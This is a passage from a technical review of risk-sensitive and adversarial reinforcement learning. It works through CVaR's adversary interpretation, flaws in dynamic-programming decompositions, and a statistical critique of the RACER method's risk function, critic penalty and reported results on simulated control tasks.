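Chow and colleagues prove that the lowest expected return such an adversary can cause is the conditional value at risk at level 1/η. A trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary's factors multiply into one weight for the whole trajectory. This weight lies between 0 and η and averages 1. The adversary does the most damage by giving weight η to the worst trajectories until their reweighted probabilities add up to 1, and weight 0 to the rest. With a hundred equally likely walks and η = 10, the probability of each of the ten worst walks rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the other ninety no longer happen.

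The budget forces the adversary to choose when to act. If it makes an early stumble five times as likely, it can then at most double the probability of anything that follows in that walk. By contrast, an adversary that may double a probability at every step can make a ten-step trajectory 1,024 times as likely. Chow and colleagues call such per-step limits very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step. In general, the budgeted adversary has to take the episode's history into account, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out.

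Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a map of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles. A vehicle had to reach a destination. Each move cost 1 and had a 5 percent chance of taking the vehicle to a random neighbouring square, and a collision cost 40 and ended the run. They computed one policy that minimised the average cost and a second that minimised the average cost over the worst 11 percent of outcomes, which corresponds to a budget of about 9. Then they moved each obstacle by one square with a probability of one half and ran both policies 400 times. The first policy failed more than 120 times and the second 5 times. On successful runs, the second policy had an average cost of 18.9, compared with 18.1 for the first.

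That is a large gain for a 4 percent longer trip, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The budgeted adversary can only change the odds of events that are already possible, and a shifted obstacle makes a collision possible where it was impossible before. The cautious policy did well because it kept its distance from obstacles, which also helps when the map is wrong.

### A mistake in the dynamic programming

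Chow and colleagues computed the cautious policy using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode, and treated the current risk level as an extra part of the state. They believed this found the best policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail to find it, however finely the risk levels are divided.

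Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states, A and B. In B the agent receives 10. In A it can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The goal is to maximise the mean of the worst half of outcomes, so the adversary's budget is 2.

With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes has a mean of 0 because every outcome in it is 0. With the gamble, the loss of 50 has a total probability of 0.2, and outcomes of 10 fill the other 0.3 of the worst half, so the mean is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable score is therefore 0, but the dynamic programme returns 4.

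The error comes from the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to an action in A, and the adversary then finds the most damaging way to use its budget. The dynamic programme in effect lets the agent choose after seeing how much of the budget the adversary used to bring it to A. If the adversary used the whole budget on that, it couldn't make the gamble any worse, and the agent would gamble for an average of 40. The adversary in the dynamic programme therefore raises the probability of A only to 0.6, which gives 4. The real adversary can send the agent to A every time, because the agent has already committed to the safe action and can't switch to the gamble.

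Hau and colleagues stress that the link between conditional value at risk and the budgeted adversary is still valid, as is the method for computing the risk of a fixed policy. Older algorithms that track the reward collected so far instead of the risk level also remain valid. The failure counts in the obstacle experiment still hold because they are measurements, but the cautious route may not have been the best one.

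A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), describes a problem in which the optimal action in the same state and at the same current risk level differs for starting levels of 25, 50 and 75 percent. A single policy that depends only on the state and current risk level therefore cannot be optimal for every starting level. The prospect of such a policy had been one of the method's attractions.

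### ACReL

A learned adversary can replace the dynamic programme. In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) trained an agent and an adversary together, and gave the adversary Chow and colleagues' budget. At each step, the agent picks an action. The adversary then sees the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget η, and multiplies the probability of each state s′ by a factor δ(s′) of at most η. If the next state is s′, the budget becomes η/δ(s′).

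The budget can therefore grow. Suppose two next states are equally likely and the adversary, with a budget of 25, changes the odds to 75 percent for the bad one and 25 percent for the good one. The factors are 1.5 and 0.5. If the bad state follows, the budget falls to about 17, and if the good one follows, it rises to 50. Under the changed odds the average is still 25, so the adversary can't raise its average budget through its choice of factors. But an agent that reaches the good state despite the worse odds will face a stronger adversary afterwards.

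At the equilibrium of this game, the agent's policy maximises conditional value at risk at level 1/η, and a policy close to the equilibrium is correspondingly close to the best score. This gives the adversary's strength an exact meaning. Pinto and colleagues had compared their cap on force to a percentile of returns, but Godbout and colleagues point out that nobody can work out which percentile a given force corresponds to. Their own convergence proof assumes smooth and convex rewards and transitions. They admit that convexity is restrictive, and a walker's contacts with the ground would not satisfy it.

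The experiments used a small grid in which the agent walks around a pool of lava. It loses 0.035 per step, gains 1 at the goal and loses 1 in the lava. One move in ten is random. With budgets of 1, 25 and 100, the agents took paths progressively further from the lava.

The adversary was most active at the start, where the agent stands next to the lava. In the open area far from both lava and goal, it helped the agent by making unintended moves rarer than the natural 10 percent. This recovered some budget, which it used to attack again when the agent came back towards the lava near the goal. Without being told which squares were dangerous, it learned to use its budget in the risky places, where its influence had the most effect. An episode budget stops the adversary from attacking everywhere, but gives it no reason to hold back when the agent is close to failure.

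ACReL was also fairly reliable. After 5 million steps, 2, 1 and 1 of 10 runs failed at the three budgets. IQN-CVaR, a standard risk-sensitive algorithm without an adversary, failed in 4, 2 and 8 runs, and in 1, 3 and 3 after twice as much training. A run counted as a failure if the agent walked to a wall and waited there until time ran out. Godbout and colleagues did not count agents that learned to jump straight into the lava, which ends the step costs early and scores −1.07 instead of −1.4, so the number of agents that never learned to reach the goal may be higher. The paths they used as the true optimum also came from Chow and colleagues' dynamic programming, and Hau and colleagues' proof makes those paths a less certain basis for comparison.

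### When the worst episodes are all alike

An adversary with a limited budget can still deprive the agent of a learning signal. For example, the usual policy gradient method for conditional value at risk runs a batch of episodes and updates the policy only on the worst ones, so at level 10 percent it discards nine episodes out of ten.

Suppose that a walker falls at the first step in 30 percent of its episodes and gets the same return each time. If it trains on only the worst 10 percent of episodes, these are all identical falls. Their returns are equal, so the gradient is zero, and the update leaves out the successful 70 percent. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". A batch can avoid this only if, by chance, it contains so few falls that its worst 10 percent includes a better episode. The paper proves that the probability of this shrinks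 exponentially with the gap between the share of identical failures (here 30 percent) and the chosen risk level (here 10 percent).

This is the problem of uninformative failures again, at the level of whole episodes, and it makes conditional value at risk an awkward objective for a beginner that fails often. The problem is less severe with the entropic adversary, which never reduces the weight of a good outcome to zero. In the first row of the table above, the good state keeps a probability of 0.12. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses the problem for conditional value at risk by adding a second gradient, based on quantiles of the tail of returns, through which successful episodes also affect the policy. In its tests, this method learned cautious policies with high returns in cases where other methods failed.

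### An adversary that looks for risky states

Pan and colleagues' risk-averse version of RARL builds caution into both players directly. Each player's critics are ten output heads of one network, which give ten estimates Q¹ to Q¹⁰ of an action's value. The players then choose actions by these scores:

- protagonist: Q_P(s,a) − λ Var[Q_Pᵏ(s,a)]
- adversary: Q_A(s,a) + λ Var[Q_Aᵏ(s,a)]

The variance is over the ten heads, and λ is 0.1 for both players. If accelerating has an average value of 3.0 with a variance of 4, and braking has 2.8 with a variance of 0.5, the protagonist scores accelerating 2.6 and braking 2.75, so it brakes. Pan and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum when the two λ are equal, but the variance terms need not cancel because each player computes the variance from its own heads.

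The protagonist's formula resembles the small-θ version of entropic risk, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. But entropic risk uses the variance of the returns, while the protagonist's formula uses the variance across the ten heads' estimates. If the car has taken a gamble ten thousand times, the returns may vary widely even though all ten heads give the same estimate.

The experiments took place in TORCS, a racing simulator, on an oval speedway. The input is four successive camera images, and the nine available actions combine steering with accelerating or slowing down. The reward increases with the car's speed along the road and decreases when the car drives across the road or away from the middle. The protagonist trains alone for 550,000 steps, and then the adversary controls the car for one step after every ten of the protagonist's.

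Pan and colleagues compared six kinds of training. The table gives the average penalty per episode from crashes and stuck cars, so numbers closer to zero are better. In the random test, one random action followed every ten actions by the agent. In the adversarial test, a trained adversary chose the extra action instead.

| Training | No disturbance | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
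| One head, alone | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads, alone | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Same, with cautious protagonist | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Same, with both variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If each crash brings the penalty of 2.5 points once, the last agent crashed about once in 25 episodes under attack, and the first crashed more than once per episode. After training with random disturbances, caution alone improved the score against the adversary only from −2.1 to −2.0. Training against an ordinary adversary raised it to −1.0, and adding the two variance terms raised it to −0.1.

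The experiment doesn't show how much of that last step came from the adversary's risk-seeking and how much from the protagonist's risk aversion. No run combined a risk-averse protagonist with an ordinary adversary, and that pairing might have done just as well. The figures are also averages of best results on a single track. Pan and colleagues describe the test adversary only as a trained one, so it may have resembled the adversary that the last agent trained against.

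It is still useful to send an adversary after risky states, because crashes are rare and an agent can't learn to avoid what it never experiences. Random disturbances seldom cause a crash, since the car has to steer the wrong way for many steps in a row. An adversary that only lowers the average return may just slow the car down. Pan and colleagues argue that deliberately searching for catastrophes also gives better estimates of how likely they are. The variance term should stop attracting the adversary to crashes once they are familiar, just as it would stop attracting it to falls once a walker has fallen many times.

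That last advantage depends on which critics disagree. The adversary uses its own critics, which learn only from its own steps, or one step in eleven. They may remain uncertain about situations that the protagonist mastered long ago, or agree about ones it still handles badly. High disagreement also doesn't indicate whether the car can still recover. Wu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in their method RACER, whose adversary attacks less strongly in risky states, but they define risk as closeness to failure.

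### More risk aversion, then too much

If risk aversion amounts to training against a limited adversary, more of it should help up to a point and then do harm. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) found this pattern in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. They trained agents on the entropic risk of the return, without an actual adversary. Their risk parameter β equals −θ, so a more negative β corresponds to a stronger implied adversary.

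They then computed a *certified lower bound* for each policy, a score the policy should reach however an attacker changes its observations within a given perturbation budget. The method adds Gaussian noise to the observations, which limits how much a small shift can change the distribution of what the agent sees. It uses that limit to calculate the worst possible score. The result holds with 99 percent confidence because the method relies on sampled episodes.

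In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, cautious agents generally had higher bounds than an agent trained on average return, especially with large perturbation budgets. The bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. This happened even when the certificate was for average return, which the cautious agents were not trained to maximise. Bounds also rose and then fell in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and in a machine-repair problem.

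The machine example shows why. The machine wears out through ten levels, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine has reached the last level. The best policy is to repair once wear passes some threshold. A cautious agent has a lower threshold, so it is still likely to repair the machine in time if a false reading makes the machine look healthier than it is. An agent that is too cautious pays for repairs the machine doesn't need yet.

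The evidence has weak points. Only one setting, −0.8, lies beyond the peak. Li and colleagues rescaled the rewards, so −0.7 is not a recommendation for other tasks. To make the calculation possible, they also assumed that the attacker disturbs only the first observation of an episode. A certified bound is a guarantee, so it can fall while the policy's actual performance under attack stays the same.

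Early repair, like the walker's slower, wider gait, is the right response to an adversary stronger than the one the agent will face. The decline at −0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily come from a lost learning signal.

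## Penalising the adversary when the agent is already in danger

The entropic adversary doesn't attack a fallen walker because it has nothing left to gain. RACER, a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues, also reduces the adversary's reward for every step the walker spends in a state that is dangerous according to a hand-written risk function, R(s).

A separate part of RACER also discourages disagreement between the two critics of soft actor-critic. Wu and colleagues tested both parts on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems.

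### The risk function

The risk function is a weighted sum with one term for each kind of danger:

R(s) = β₁R₁(s₁) + β₂R₂(s₂) + … + β_dR_d(s_d)

Each sᵢ is one measured quantity, such as torso height. Rᵢ is zero when sᵢ is on the safe side of its threshold εᵢ and grows linearly with the distance past it. It equals max(0, εᵢ − sᵢ) if low values are dangerous and max(0, sᵢ − εᵢ) if high values are. The nonnegative weight βᵢ sets how much Rᵢ counts.

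The protagonist still receives its usual reward r_p. The adversary receives

r_a = −(r_p + R(s))

Wu and colleagues chose three terms for each task:

| Task | What adds to R(s) |
|---|---|
| Walker-Run | torso height below 1.2; uprightness below 1; speed above 2 |
| Hopper-Stand | torso height below 0.6; speed above 5; size of the motor command |
| Cheetah-Run | torso height below 0.5; pitch above 0.5; speed above v_min + 5 |
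| Cartpole-Balance | pole angle above 0.1; angular velocity above 5; size of the motor command |

On two tasks, R depends on the protagonist's action as well as the state, because it includes the size of the motor command. The motor-command term also has no threshold. When the adversary pushes the pole and the cart has to work hard to catch it, the term penalises the adversary for the cart's effort, so it acts roughly like a penalty on pushing. The angle terms, as written, cover only one direction. If the pole's angle is negative when it leans left, the adversary can knock it over to the left without incurring the angle penalty.

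A sum of separate terms also misses dangers that come from a combination of quantities. The standing robot from the inverted pendulum model is safe when leaning 8 cm forward while moving back at 0.2 m/s, and when upright and moving forward at 0.2 m/s. But it is certain to fall when leaning 8 cm forward and moving forward at 0.2 m/s. If R(s) has one term for lean and one for speed, and it is zero in both safe states, it is also zero in the third. The adversary's critic can partly make up for this, because it learns which states lead to a penalty later.

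### A fallen, a slow and a fast walker

*Walker-Run* pays the protagonist between 0 and 1 at each step. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the formula:

r_p = (3·stand + upright)/4 × (5·move + 1)/6

The three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and measure the walker's height, posture and speed. The target speed is 8, so *move* can be treated as the speed divided by 8.

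When all three weights in R(s) are 1, a walker lying still on the floor with its torso at a height of 0.2 and an uprightness of 0 has R(s) = 2, because it is 1.0 below both the height threshold and the uprightness threshold. Its own reward is close to zero, say 0.02. The other walkers in the table are fully upright with their torsos above 1.2, so only their speed can add risk.

| Walker | r_p | R(s) | Ordinary adversary's reward | RACER adversary's reward |
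|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 0.02 | 2 | −0.02 | −2.02 |
| Upright, speed 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Upright, speed 4 | 0.58 | 2 | −0.58 | −2.58 |
| Upright, speed 8 | 1.00 | 6 | −1.00 | −7.00 |

An ordinary adversary does best when the walker has fallen, whereas RACER's adversary does best when the walker stays upright but makes no progress. It would do slightly better if the walker also stood motionless. The protagonist would then earn a reward of 0.17, and the adversary would lose the same amount.

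Once the walker has fallen, the RACER adversary gains 1.75 in reward per step by getting it back to a slow walk. This gives the adversary an incentive to help the walker up, if forces on the feet can do that. Godbout and colleagues' adversary also sometimes helped its agent, to regain some of its budget.

This depends on the weights. If the height and uprightness weights are both β, the adversary loses 0.02 + 2β per step with the fallen walker and 0.27 with the slow walker. When β is below about 0.125, the fallen walker gives the smaller loss, so the adversary still does best by knocking the walker over.

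### A charge on states, with no limit on force

RACER, which Wu and colleagues describe as adapting the strength of the attack to the state, does so only indirectly. The adversary's reward doesn't include the force, and the cap on the force is 1.0 in every state, so the adversary can push a stumbling walker as hard as a steady one.

Once the walker is on the floor and can't get up, the adversary loses 2.02 per step whether it pushes or rests, so it has no incentive to push gently. In soft actor-critic, the entropy bonus then favours random pushes, which may be strong.

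The penalty affects the adversary's behaviour before the agent is in danger, because the adversary's critic predicts it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to about a hundred times its value over a long episode. Suppose the adversary can topple a walker running at speed 3, which would then never get up. Toppling it raises an ordinary adversary's total reward from −48 to −2. The same attack would lower the total for RACER's adversary from −148 to −202, so that adversary leaves the walker standing. This restraint may give the protagonist little practice near failure, which a later section discusses.

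If a rule instead lowered the cap on force as R(s) rose, the adversary would still aim for a fall and push hard while the walker was steady, but its pushes would weaken as the walker began to topple. Wu and colleagues plot returns and visited states but not force against R(s), so their results don't show how much the adversary's pushes weaken when the walker is in danger.

RACER's penalty also relies on the episode continuing after a fall, as it does in Walker-Run. The adversary's reward is never positive in this task, so if a fall ended the episode, the adversary could avoid further negative reward by causing one. Using RACER on such a task would require an additional penalty for ending the episode. In one task, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, Reddi and colleagues ended the episode when the robot flipped over, to avoid filling the data with "junk transitions" from a position that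 is hard to escape. This removes the useless data more directly than RACER does, but it gives the adversary no reason to avoid flipping the robot.

### The game is no longer zero-sum

The two players' rewards sum to −R(s), which is zero only in safe states. Wu and colleagues introduce their method with the theory of zero-sum games and call it a form of minimax optimisation, but the minimax theorem doesn't cover the game in RACER.

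At the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the protagonist has a guarantee. No adversary with the same powers can push its expected return below the value of the game. A small example shows how RACER's charge removes this guarantee. The walker chooses a wide or a narrow gait, and the adversary chooses to drag on its feet or to trip it. The numbers are the walker's returns:

| | Drag | Trip |
|---|---|---|
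| Wide gait | 5 | 4 |
| Narrow gait | 7 | 0 |

Without a charge, the only equilibrium is the wide gait against tripping, and the wide gait gives the walker at least 4 whatever the adversary does. Now suppose that tripping a walker with a narrow gait makes it fall, and that the adversary is charged 10 for the fall. The adversary then gets −7 for dragging a walker with a narrow gait and −10 for tripping it, so it drags. The walker's best reply to dragging is the narrow gait, so these two choices form a second equilibrium, in which the walker's return is 7.

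The first equilibrium still exists too, and which one the players reach depends on where training starts. If they reach the second, the walker looks better in training but gets 0 the first time something trips it.

Adding R(s) to the protagonist's reward would make the game zero-sum again, but would also reward the protagonist for falling over. A designer who wants to penalise only the adversary for falls has to give up the zero-sum property.

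### Counting fast running as danger

The speed term for the walker is hard to justify. Its threshold is 2 and the task's target speed is 8, so a walker moving at the target speed has a risk of 6, three times that of the fallen walker. A walker that stays at the threshold receives a reward of only 0.375 per step.

The term also increases the adversary's reward for attacking a fast walker, because slowing the walker down lowers R(s) as well as r_p. Slowing it from speed 8 to speed 2 gives an ordinary adversary 0.625 more reward per step and RACER's adversary 6.625 more. Wu and colleagues intend the opposite effect, writing that the term suppresses destructive attacks in risky states.

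With weights of 1, this term even cancels the protection against falls. Above a speed of about 3.5, the adversary scores higher when the walker is on the floor than when it keeps running. If the adversary topples a walker running at speed 4 and the walker stays down, the adversary's total rises from about −258 to −202. Slowing the walker to a walking pace would raise the total further, but the adversary may not be able to do that with forces on the feet.

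Walkers do reach such speeds. The scores are undiscounted sums over 500 steps, with a maximum of 500. RACER's walkers averaged 299.9 under attack, or 0.6 per step, which requires an average speed of at least 4.2. The speed term is therefore active during ordinary successful running by the end of training.

Wu and colleagues give the cheetah's threshold as v_min + 5 but don't give a value for v_min. According to *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the cheetah's reward rises with its speed up to 10 metres per second. If v_min is 0, the penalty applies whenever the cheetah runs faster than 5 metres per second. If v_min is 5 or more, the penalty is zero at all speeds where running faster would earn more reward.

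Some speed limit may be justified, since a robot moving very fast can be harder to control. For the walker, the limit would have to be well above 8, or success would be classed as danger.

### How RACER learns its weights

The weights β could correct this problem by shrinking the speed term. Wu and colleagues write that they optimise the weights jointly with the policies, through gradients "induced by the agent's objective". They don't say which agent they mean, and they give no starting values, bounds, update rule or final values for the weights, so their description fits very different methods.

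If the weights are trained to maximise the adversary's return, the penalty can disappear. Raising any βᵢ lowers that return at a rate equal to the discounted sum of Rᵢ over the episode, so the gradient lowers every weight until it reaches zero, which removes the penalty, or some lower bound. If the weights must add up to 1, the gradient instead moves all the weight to whichever danger occurs least.

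The protagonist's return does not contain the weights β, which affect it only through what the adversary learns. A gradient would therefore have to pass through the adversary's training, which is possible but takes a lot of compute. Following that gradient would lead to the weights that make the adversary least harmful, probably a small weight on speed and large weights on height and uprightness. The adversary might then become too weak for the protagonist to learn anything from it.

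A more standard design would limit how much of each risk the adversary may cause. The weight on a risk would rise while the adversary exceeded the limit for that risk and fall while it stayed below. Wu and colleagues call R(s) a soft constraint and the weights "constrained", which would fit this design, but they specify no limits.

If the replay buffer stores the adversary's computed rewards, changing the penalty weights also makes those rewards outdated. Unless the program recalculates them, the critic learns from a mixture of penalties computed with different weights.

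Anyone reproducing RACER therefore has to invent part of it. The worked example above uses weights of 1 only to illustrate the formula, and Wu and colleagues' learned weights may have worked better.

### Weakening, strengthening or ignoring risk

Wu and colleagues tested the idea most directly by comparing three adversaries on Walker-Run, with five random seeds each. One weakened its attacks when the walker was in a risky state, one strengthened them, and one ignored risk. Weakening the attacks gave clearly higher returns and less variation between seeds than the other two approaches. Strengthening them made training very unstable and lowered the final returns.

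The lost-signal argument predicts this result, but the same result would appear if weakening the adversary helped regardless of the states in which it was weakened. A better control would weaken the attacks by the same total amount, either at random times or only in safe states. If RACER still did better than this control, the choice of states would have to be the reason.

Wu and colleagues also don't specify how they strengthened the attacks. Flipping the sign of R(s) in the adversary's reward would reward the adversary when the walker falls, but also when it runs faster than 2. With weights of 1, the adversary would get +5 per step from a walker at speed 8 and only +1.98 from a fallen one. This would encourage the adversary to help the walker run, which doesn't fit the bad results, so Wu and colleagues may have used another rule or very different weights.

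The paper also plots the walker's torso height, uprightness and horizontal speed at 50,000 randomly sampled training steps for each method. Under ordinary adversarial training, the points are widely scattered, with many at low height, poor uprightness and almost no speed. With the risk-sensitive adversary, they cluster tightly in states where the walker is upright and moving steadily.

So the ordinary adversary does fill the training data with falls, and RACER's adversary produces far fewer. This supports the account of how falls crowd out useful experience. It doesn't show that the fallen states were uninformative in the strict sense, because that would require measuring how much the values of different actions vary within them. The plot also uses the same three quantities that R(s) penalises, so an adversary that maximises its new reward will reduce the number of low and tilted states whether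 or not this helps the walker learn. A walker that has improved for any other reason will also fall less.

### Why attacks make two critics disagree

The other part of RACER concerns each player's two critics, which start from different random parameters. In ordinary training, both are trained on much the same outcomes for the same state and action, and their estimates move closer together.

An adversary that keeps learning disturbs this process. The protagonist's critics receive the state and the protagonist's own action but not the adversary's push, so the same input can lead to a fall one time and a clean step the next. The replay buffer holds a million steps, and each player collects only about 500,000 over a full run, so when training ends the buffer still mixes outcomes from the earliest adversary with those from later versions. The adversary also pushes the walker into unusual states,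 where the critics have few examples and extrapolate differently from one another.

Soft actor-critic uses the lower of its two critics' value estimates, so disagreement between them lowers the targets, and the error accumulates from step to step. If the critics differ by a steady 0.1 in every state, each target is about 0.05 too low. With γ = 0.99, the estimates end up about 5 too low, which is large when typical values are around 50.

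The error matters because the critics disagree more about some actions than others. If it were equal for every action, it would do little harm, because only differences between actions affect the policy. A long stride whose result depends heavily on the adversary gets a lower estimate than a short one with a predictable result, even if the long stride is better on average. In their earlier work on UACER, Wu and colleagues warned that taking the lower estimate can suppress good actions in this way and make the agent too cautious.

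RACER adds a penalty on disagreement to the critics' loss. If q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates for the same state and action, the penalty is the average over the replay buffer of

(q₀ − q₁)² / (4(S + δ))

where S is the average size of the estimates and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator divided by 4 is the variance of the two estimates. A coefficient λ multiplies the penalty before it joins the usual squared errors, and Wu and colleagues chose λ = 0.0001 for both players. The target still uses the lower estimate.

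Dividing the penalty by S makes the right λ depend on the reward scale, although the division is meant to let λ suit tasks with different scales. If all rewards become ten times larger, the critics' squared errors grow a hundredfold but the penalty grows only tenfold, so its relative weight falls to a tenth. Without the division, both would grow a hundredfold and the balance would stay the same.

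At λ = 0.0001, the penalty is also extremely small. Suppose the critics estimate 48 and 52 and the target is 49. The squared error pulls the lower estimate up with a gradient of 2, while the penalty pulls it up with a gradient of 0.0001 × 4/(2 × 50) = 0.000004, which is half a million times weaker. Even at λ = 0.01, the penalty would be five thousand times weaker. Unless the program differs from the published formula, this term seems unlikely to bring the critics noticeably closer together.

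Wu and colleagues show heatmaps in which RACER's critics disagree less than those of QARL, the method by Reddi and colleagues that RACER builds on. But that comparison includes the risk-sensitive adversary, which could reduce disagreement by itself. A walker that spends less time in strange postures probably reaches fewer states where the critics disagree.

### Five values of the coefficient

The tests of λ support this suspicion. Each number below is the average return over a range of changed masses, frictions and similar properties, with no adversary.

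| λ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213.6 | 93.0 | 232.9 | 295.1 |
| 0.00001 | 238.5 | 67.0 | 231.9 | 293.5 |
| 0.0001 | 263.5 | 131.8 | 240.8 | 301.5 |
| 0.001 | 205.2 | 88.1 | 220.6 | 285.5 |
| 0.01 | 216.2 | 122.0 | 240.2 | 298.0 |

The chosen value of λ, 0.0001, scores highest on all four tasks. At 0.001, the scores on all four tasks are lower than at λ = 0, but at 0.01 they are higher than at λ = 0 again. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a moderate value giving the best balance between agreement and diversity. But scores wouldn't normally dip and then recover as λ increased past such an optimum.

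Random variation explains the pattern better. On Walker-Run, individual seeds at a given λ have a standard deviation of about 51, so averages over five seeds should have a standard deviation of about 51/√5 ≈ 23. The five averages in the Walker-Run column have a standard deviation of 24, almost exactly what one would expect if λ made no difference.

Choosing the best of several equivalent settings also inflates the result. On this task, the highest of five averages that differ only by chance is expected to be about 27 points above their mean.

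The λ = 0 row is also a problem because Wu and colleagues label it as QARL, which has neither of RACER's parts. If the other rows include the risk-sensitive adversary, moving from λ = 0 to any other value changes both λ and the adversary, and the table doesn't show how much each change contributes.

### Which part helps, and what QARL contributes

Wu and colleagues separated these effects with an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. They compared full RACER with the risk-sensitive adversary alone, the critic penalty alone and neither. Removing either part lowered the learning curves somewhat, and removing both lowered them most. The risk-sensitive adversary mainly sped up early training. The critic penalty made the curves smoother and reduced the variation between seeds.

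It makes sense that the adversary helps early in training. The agent falls easily at that stage, so it benefits most then from an adversary that avoids causing falls. The agent also runs slowly, so the speed term is seldom active. The benefit of the critic penalty is harder to explain because the penalty is so small, and with five seeds per curve, a smoother curve could be due to chance.

The tested version of RACER also includes QARL's own protection for inexperienced agents, which starts with an almost random adversary and makes it more purposeful as training proceeds. The adversary is therefore still restrained in the ablation's "neither part" condition. The ablation measures what RACER adds to a curriculum, and the gain over an unrestrained adversary might be larger.

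The two methods may also interact. QARL controls the adversary's randomness through a temperature, but the randomness at a given temperature also depends on how far apart the values of the adversary's actions are. R(s) spreads these values out. In the worked example, the difference between a fallen and a slow walker is 0.25 per step for the ordinary adversary and 1.75 for RACER's. RACER's adversary will therefore tend to act less randomly at the same temperature, so adding R(s) also changes the effect of QARL's schedule.

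Wu and colleagues also tested RACER without the curriculum, by adding both of its parts to RARL and to MixedNE-LD, a method that adds noise to the players' updates to help them escape poor solutions. Both methods reached higher returns on Cheetah-Run with these additions. This is evidence that RACER doesn't depend on QARL, but it comes from only one task, and the falls that suggested the method happened in a different one, the walker task.

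### Results against fresh adversaries

Wu and colleagues ran the fresh-adversary test last. Besides RARL, QARL and MixedNE-LD, they included CAT, which raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. The table gives average returns over five seeds with standard deviations. The last column gives Welch's t (the difference between the averages divided by its standard error) for RACER against the best of these four methods. With five seeds, t has to exceed roughly 2.3 to 2.4 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

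| Task | RACER | QARL | Best rival | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | RARL, 257.7 ± 50.3 | 1.4 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | RARL, 153.4 ± 111.5 | 0.4 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | QARL, 292.9 ± 42.1 | 0.8 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | QARL, 498.3 ± 0.6 | 0.9 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from the variation between seeds. On Walker-Run, the most favourable of the four, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if RACER and RARL were equally good. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 20 seeds per method. Cartpole-Balance is not useful for ranking the leading methods, because three of them score within three points of the maximum of 500.

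RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, which would happen only about once in 81 tries if RACER, RARL and QARL were equally good. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Wu and colleagues picked λ based on performance on the same four tasks. RACER may well be a modest improvement, but these results don't establish that.

This test gives little support to the claim that RACER varies less between seeds. On the walker, its standard deviation is about the same as QARL's and nearly twice CAT's. On the hopper, RARL and CAT both vary much less than RACER. RACER's standard deviation there is as large as its average, so the agent must have learned to stand fairly well in some runs and barely learned in others.

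Wu and colleagues describe the test both as training an adversary against the frozen protagonist and as continuing to optimise one, so it is unclear how the test adversaries were initialised. If each started as the adversary from training, RACER's adversary would already have learned to avoid causing falls and might need longer to become dangerous, which would favour RACER.

They also didn't attack the agents that trained with ordinary soft actor-critic, reasoning that this method has no adversary. But a policy that trained without an adversary can still be frozen and attacked, as Pinto and colleagues did with their baseline. The walker that trained alone scored 260.9 without an attack, slightly above RARL's 257.7 under attack. Attacking that walker would have shown whether the test adversary is strong enough to do much harm.

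RACER's walker result looks less impressive beside UACER's. UACER uses five critics for each player and takes the average of their estimates plus a bonus for disagreement, whereas soft actor-critic takes the lowest estimate. The bonus starts at one standard deviation of the five estimates and shrinks to about a fifth of that by the end of training. UACER's adversary is the same as QARL's, with no penalty for dangerous states. Wu and colleagues report scores of 342.0 ± 8.5 on Walker-Run and 312.6 ± 30.4 on Cheetah-Run, both higher than RACER's. The RACER experiments don't include UACER, but the two papers give identical figures for the four rival methods on these two tasks.

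The RACER paper describes the ± as the standard deviation, but the UACER paper describes it as the standard error. If it is the standard deviation, UACER's lead over RARL on the walker has a t-statistic of 3.7, which five seeds are enough to support. If it is the standard error, that t-statistic drops to about 1.7, and RACER's drops from 1.4 to 0.6.

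## Limiting attacks so that the task stays solvable

RACER's protection depends on a person listing the right dangers in R(s). Schott and colleagues' *reward-preserving attacks* don't require such a list because the method limits each attack according to the return an agent could still earn under it.

A useful limit must allow only weak attacks on a narrow bridge, where a strong attack would make crossing impossible, but allow stronger attacks on open ground. The limit must adjust without anyone specifying where the bridge is.

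Schott and colleagues use a small grid world to show what happens without such a limit. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives +1 for reaching the top-left corner, but some squares end the episode with −1. The adversary changes where the agent's moves lead. Against a strong adversary, the computed policy avoids the path to the goal. This makes sense because if the adversary can push the agent into a losing square on 60 percent of attempts, an attempt is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while staying away loses nothing. When the attacks must preserve some of the reward, the computed policy heads for the goal and still allows for some disturbance.

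### A floor under every action

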